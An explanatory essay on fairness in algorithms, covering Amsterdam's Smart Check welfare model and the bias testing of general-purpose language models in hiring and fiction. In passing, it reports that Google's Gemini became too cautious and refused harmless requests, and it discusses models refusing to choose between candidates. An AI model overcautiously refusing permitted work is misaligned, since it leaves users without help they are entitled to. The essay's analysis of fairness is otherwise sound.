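The labels were a deeper problem, because the city used investigators' judgements both to train the model and to decide which of its flags were wrong. If investigators were quicker to find fault with migrants, the model would learn this label bias, and the tests would count some of its mistakes as successes. Reweighting cannot correct this, since it changes how much each case counts but leaves wrong labels in place.

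European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse. The city instead sent counts of right and wrong decisions, broken down separately in eight ways, such as by sex or by citizenship. These counts cannot show how a higher threshold would have affected each group, or whether de Zwart was right to worry about migrant women. The city also could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some of its new figures differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse had to trust the city's numbers, but it saw no sign that anyone had altered them, and they largely agreed with internal reports.

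### The caseworkers' biases

Before the pilot, the city had also checked whom its caseworkers wrongly flagged, which few organisations do before they introduce a model.

| Who chose the cases | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

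The first model was trained on the results of the caseworkers' choices but had the opposite biases, possibly because caseworkers referred Dutch applicants on weaker evidence. Investigators would then have cleared a larger share of Dutch applicants, and a model trained on those records would learn to suspect non-Dutch applicants more. In the first model's data, 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants had needed investigating. This fits the explanation, but a real difference between the groups would produce the same pattern.

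When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said this was also a decision in favour of a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose biases nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

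Berkers and Chen have a good argument against the alderman's standard, because the caseworkers could not meet it either. If the city must be certain that a method does not discriminate, it cannot let anyone choose which applications to investigate. It could choose applicants at random or investigate all of them, as it did until 2007 by visiting every applicant's home. It would be more useful to compare how many people each method wrongly investigates in each group and how many real problems it finds. The pilot did not provide that comparison, so the city had neither strong evidence that the model was worse than its staff nor evidence that would have justified replacing them.

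### Objections to the goal

Some critics would have rejected Smart Check even if it had treated every group alike. From late 2021, the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It objected to features such as year of birth, to the lack of democratic control, and to the use of so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent, but the model processed every applicant's data.

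The developers removed age and some other features but continued the project. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal like the one over childcare benefits. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they wanted to know whether the system would benefit them. The city had asked for advice on whether to build the model, but it acted only on the advice about how to build it. Elected politicians had even less influence. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said the city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

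De Zwart accepted that the city had used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend, but he still thought the project was fundamentally wrong. He told the city in November 2023 that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. The second objection is stronger. Caseworkers also risk treating people unequally, so the risk alone cannot rule out a model, but a city that exposes poor people to a new risk ought to show that they or the public benefit. The project cost roughly €535,000. If it had saved €2.4 million a year, as the city expected, it would have paid for itself in about three months, but little in the pilot supported that forecast.

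Others make the same objection to such systems in general. In *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*, an article for the Dutch publication Binnenlands Bestuur, Van Trigt (2026) reports that Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and that there is strikingly little evidence that they work. Bodaar, who helped plan Smart Check, now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. In an undated briefing, the City of Amsterdam said it wanted to treat welfare applications as requests for help and put less emphasis on checking them.

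De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive would then be only an unnecessary offer of help. But an algorithm meant to help people can still carry risks for them. Since 2022 the Dutch national benefits office has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them found through the algorithm. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the benefits office still uses it despite criticism from the national audit office, which found in 2025 that staff who look for abuse of benefits could read the advisers' notes.

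## What changes when one model serves many uses?

Amsterdam knew which decision Smart Check would inform, who would apply, and what happened to people it wrongly flagged, but the developer of a general-purpose model knows none of this. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to whatever instruction, or prompt, a person gives it, and related models make images. A company may use a model to rank job applicants while a parent uses the same model to write bedtime stories. The developer can't weigh the harm of wrongly refusing a loan against the harm of making a bad one without knowing whether anyone will use the model for lending.

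The developer still settles some tradeoffs for all of these users. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. Many use a reward model, which scores possible answers, and train the language model to write answers that score well. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and found that capable ones avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred stereotypes about gender and occupation. A language model trained on such scores may treat stereotypes just as unevenly. An employer who buys it would then get a tradeoff that nobody made with hiring in mind.

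### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that no general-purpose model can meet even one of the strict definitions of fairness that researchers have set for systems such as credit models.

Their main reason is that those definitions apply to a particular population and purpose. They cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no useful model can be fair on every population it might be applied to. In the lending example, extending loans in group B equalises the lender's approval rates at 50%. Another bank using the same rule would approve 60% of group B if 300, rather than 200, of the group's 1,000 applicants had a score of 0.9. A language model is used with many populations, and the groups that need protection differ between them.

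Developers can't solve this by removing sensitive information. A lender can delete a column that records sex, but ordinary writing is full of such facts. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the word "Portugal", the reader no longer knows why the trip was easy. A fact that should not affect a loan, such as pregnancy, can also be essential in medicine, so removing everything that is sensitive in some use would make a model much less useful in others.

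Developers can also produce an unfair system by combining models that each seem fair on their own. One model might summarise every CV with equal accuracy, and another might give identical summaries the same rank. If the summaries leave out the reasons for career breaks, the ranking could still disadvantage mothers.

Some affected people, such as website owners, are neither users nor decision subjects. A search engine can share visitors fairly among websites about coffee, but a language model can explain how to roast the beans without sending visitors to any of them. Anthis and colleagues point out that a rule for sharing visitors fairly means little if the websites receive no visitors.

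This is a strong case against ever certifying a model as fair for all uses, but a weaker guide to how unfair models must be in practice. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically or measure how far a model could satisfy fairness measures in real settings. They also suggest that a capable model might one day follow a general instruction to apply whatever kind of fairness the context requires. To do that, it would have to recognise when groups should be treated alike and when they should not.

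### When treating groups alike is a mistake

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini model found that its image generator varied people's race and sex even when prompts described historical settings where almost everyone was a white man. Some of its pictures showed racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people that August.

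Gemini's correction for diversity in its images made sense for a prompt such as "a doctor", where showing only white men would misrepresent the profession, but it produced historically false images for "a German soldier in 1943". Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders complained they had too little information about how Gemini produced the images, so they could not easily trace the fault.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research encourages this kind of mistake. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models, and found that 32 rewarded treating groups identically. They then wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

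Four of the eight benchmarks test facts. In one question, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the model must choose whether the shop could forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because American employers must make reasonable allowances for religion. The other four benchmarks require value judgments, such as whether a stereotype is more harmful when applied to one group than to another.

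Wang and colleagues use two measures:

- Difference awareness is the share of the 1,000 questions with a real difference on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those right answers, divided by the same number plus the cases where the model distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike.

Suppose a model picks the right group 600 times and draws 200 false distinctions. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. If a new prompt encourages it to notice differences, it might pick the right group 800 times but draw 500 false distinctions. Difference awareness would rise to 0.8 and contextual awareness would fall to 0.62. Wang and colleagues found this tradeoff when they tried such prompts.

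They tested ten models in late 2024. The two that looked fairest on popular benchmarks, with scores of at least 0.95 out of 1, seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. They also tried four prompts that other teams had designed to reduce bias, and these nearly always made difference awareness worse. Given these prompts, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said that neither sex was.

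The value-based results need more caution. One benchmark treats support for greater efforts to recruit underrepresented groups as the correct answer, which an opponent of affirmative action would dispute. Wang and colleagues recommend that people use only the benchmarks that suit their purpose and values. The questions are also all multiple choice, and few people use a language model that way.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation. Models may be able to recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they must also decide what follows from them. The paper's remedy is to have the model first identify any differences that matter and then decide. This improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. If it also works outside benchmarks, deployers could correct part of the problem themselves, without retraining.

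### What general tests miss

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a deployer could skip its own testing for stereotypes about gender and jobs by choosing the model that scores best on a general bias benchmark. The study's abstract tests used short, artificial sentences. In one, the model had to work out whether "she" meant the physician or the secretary. In the realistic tasks, the model wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Each task covered 40 occupations.

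Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on all three abstract tests. Across three measures and three realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. Four Google models gave similar results. Results also agreed poorly across the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories did not predict a good result for language exercises.

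Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same problem. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the tests detected gender bias about occupations. On the other two, both widely cited, most models had learned to give neutral answers almost every time. The researchers measured how well the eight tests' rankings of the models agreed, using a statistic that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The result was 0.07, below the 0.12 that random rankings would average. With nine models and only 12 to 40 questions per test, the comparison can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

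Even the direction of the bias depended on the task. Models followed gender stereotypes when writing character descriptions, but when choosing between two equally good job candidates, they picked the woman about two thirds of the time. In a similar test of social class, they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. Real candidates are rarely exactly equal, so the effect on actual hiring would probably be smaller.

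Results from bias tests can also go out of date. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed in the name, including 24,024 pairs per model to test for racial bias. The direction of bias reversed between older and newer generations of models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about which sex models favour, and suggests that the wording of the task and the job description may explain the disagreement. An employer who tests one model with one prompt therefore learns little about the next version or a different prompt.

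Language models increasingly act for people, for example by sending messages or filling in forms. A model can describe two groups in the same terms and still treat them differently, so *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests what models do in such roles. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) observed how models hold or change their positions during deliberation and found that this gave more consistent signals across three benchmarks. This is some evidence for keeping general tests, although it compares benchmarks with one another and not with real uses.

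### Choosing measures for one use

In *Bring Your Own Prompts*, Bouchard (2024) proposes that deployers test a model on the prompts they expect to give it. He defines a use case as a model and a population of prompts, and chooses measures by asking three questions.

1. What does the model produce? It may write free text, put people or things into categories, or recommend a list.
2. Do the prompts mention protected characteristics? If they do, the deployer may need to change only the group, for example from "he" to "she", and compare the outputs.
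3. What matters to the people with a stake in the use? If they want equal selection rates, the deployer compares those. If they care about errors, the choice of error rate again depends on whether selection helps people or punishes them.

For free text, Bouchard measures how often outputs are toxic or stereotyped. He tested five models on five sets of prompts, with about 25,000 responses for each combination. This table gives the share of toxic responses for three of the models on three of the sets.

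| Model | Prompts likely to provoke toxic text | Non-toxic prompts | Summaries of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

A company that wanted only summaries would greatly overestimate its risk if it relied on the provocative prompts. The ranking of models also depends on the prompts. Flash-Lite did worse than Pro on provocative prompts but better on non-toxic ones. The choice of model still matters. Bouchard concludes that results vary more between sets of prompts than between models, but this is not always so. The five models ranged from 18% to 65% on the provocative prompts, while GPT-4o ranged only from 0% to 18% across all five sets.

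In his comparisons of paired prompts, models gave quite different answers to open-ended prompts about men and women, which he interprets as a response to gender. But a model's answers can also vary when the same open-ended prompt is repeated. A deployer should measure that variation before attributing a difference to the group named in the prompt.

Bouchard's method works only if the deployer can predict the prompts users will send, and the operator of a public chatbot often cannot. It also leaves the deployer to decide how much bias is acceptable.

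### Ranking applicants and writing fiction

Suppose a publisher uses one model both to shortlist job applicants and to help its authors draft fiction.

To test the shortlisting, the publisher takes 1,000 CVs and makes two versions of each, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. The model shortlists both versions of 170 CVs, only the woman's version of 60, only the man's version of 20, and neither version of the remaining 750. The selection rates are 23% for women and 19% for men. The men's rate is 83% of the women's, which passes the four-fifths rule, yet changing only the name changed the outcome for 80 of the 1,000 CVs. The publisher can hide names from the model with almost no loss, because a name doesn't indicate how well someone would do the job. It would then have to test again, since the model might infer an applicant's sex from other details.

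Suppose the model writes 1,000 fictional stories about nurses, and 950 of the nurses are women, in a country where 88% of real nurses are. No particular character should have been a man, so true and false positive rates don't apply. Any harm comes from the pattern across many stories, which might affect what children think they can become. Reducing the number to 880 would make the stories more realistic as a set. Reducing it to 500 might widen children's ideas of what they can become, but it would annoy an author writing about a hospital in the 1950s.

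| | Ranking applicants | Drafting fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Who can lose | Good applicants whom the model ranks too low, and the employer | Authors who get a false or bland draft, and groups that stories repeatedly stereotype |
| What to measure | Effect of changing the name, selection and error rates by group, later job performance | Characters' jobs and traits across many stories, historical accuracy, refusals |
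| Should a person's group affect the output? | Almost never | Often, if the story calls for it |
| Effect of a refusal | A person makes the decision, which costs staff time | The author gets nothing, and usually nobody is safer |
| Who can correct a mistake | The employer, if it notices | The author, with another prompt |

Hiring and fiction call for different rules, and each rule would do damage in the other use. A model that ignored group membership when writing fiction would repeat Gemini's mistake. A model that reproduced real patterns when screening job applicants might prefer women for nursing jobs because most nurses are women.

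Evaluations therefore need to report refusals separately, as Guey and colleagues recommend. In their study, Claude Sonnet 4 always declined to choose between equal candidates on the basis of their names. This is arguably the right response, but counting it as perfect fairness would reward a model for doing nothing.

The publisher may also find that no single model is best at both jobs. In the same study, GPT-5.2 wrote the least stereotyped character descriptions of the ten models, and Mistral Large wrote the most stereotyped. In the hiring choices, Mistral Large had no overall preference, while GPT-5.2 picked the woman about four times in five. Each model faced only 12 hiring questions, so chance could explain the difference in hiring choices, and the publisher would need to run a larger test.

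### What developers publish

Developers report some bias results in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. One of Anthropic's cards covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), and separately measures how the model responds to harmless requests. In BBQ, a model reads a short story and is sometimes asked a question the story doesn't answer, such as which of two people failed to understand a discussion. Guey and colleagues found that most models now answer neutrally almost every time on BBQ and one other test, so a good score does little to distinguish current models.

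Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company built an automated test for this and used it to compare six models. Even-handedness may benefit an author or a student, but it does not affect whether the model ranks women and men fairly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, addresses how reducing bias affects usefulness. Anthropic reports that the models handle prompts about bias and integrity much as earlier ones did, and very rarely refuse harmless requests in this area. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. That result concerns safety in general, so it does not show how much reducing bias in particular affects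 usefulness.

Refusal rates also miss part of that downside. Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and a test that counted only refusals would have recorded those images as successes. To report the full downside, a developer could also measure how often its model gets real differences between groups right.

### Can deployers do the testing?

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work between deployers and providers. Providers are the organisations that make a model available to others, and are usually its developers. The paper recommends that both gather and share information. It does not propose a maximum gap between groups, because no figure would suit every use.

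Raman and colleagues ask providers to study how their training choices affect later uses, and to disclose which organisations use their models. If many employers rely on the same model, it may reject the same person at all of them, and nobody can discover this without knowing which employers use it. They do not ask providers to remove all bias in advance, because that can backfire. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home.

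Deployers would disclose what they use the model for, which groups their users belong to, and how the system adapts to each user. They would also test the system before and after release, on real and invented cases, and outside evaluators would test it too. Raman and colleagues warn that collecting some of this information, such as who is gay or lacks citizenship, could expose those people to surveillance, and they suggest limiting who can see it.

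Deployers can usually test a model by sending it prompts and recording the answers. Bouchard's measures need only those prompts and answers, and testing with pairs of invented CVs requires no sensitive data about real applicants. But deployers seldom have the access they need to find the cause of a bias or remove it. Anthis and colleagues note that even Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, has published little about their training data. A deployer who finds a problem can change the prompt, switch models or stop using the system. They must also test again whenever the provider updates the model.

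Lack of skill is a bigger obstacle. Zhang, Larionov and colleagues (2026) write in *FairLMs* that a fairness study requires choosing a measure, choosing a way to reduce the bias, and checking that the test data support the conclusion, and that people ordinarily use separate software for each. Their software library combines these steps, and Bouchard's LangFair automates many of his measures. With either tool, a deployer still has to decide which interests matter most. Nahar and colleagues also found that the data scientists they observed mostly ignored even ready-made templates.

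A small employer can easily run a test too small to detect bias. If it repeated the publisher's experiment with 100 CVs instead of 1,000, it might find 6 that the model shortlisted only under a woman's name and 2 only under a man's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time, so the employer could wrongly conclude that names made no difference.

Raman and colleagues would require less of small deployers, because heavy requirements could drive them out and leave the market to large companies. But an applicant loses just as much when a small employer wrongly rejects them. Providers could reduce this problem by testing their models on common uses such as hiring and publishing the test cases and results. A small employer could then run the same cases with its own prompt, which would cost far less than designing a study.
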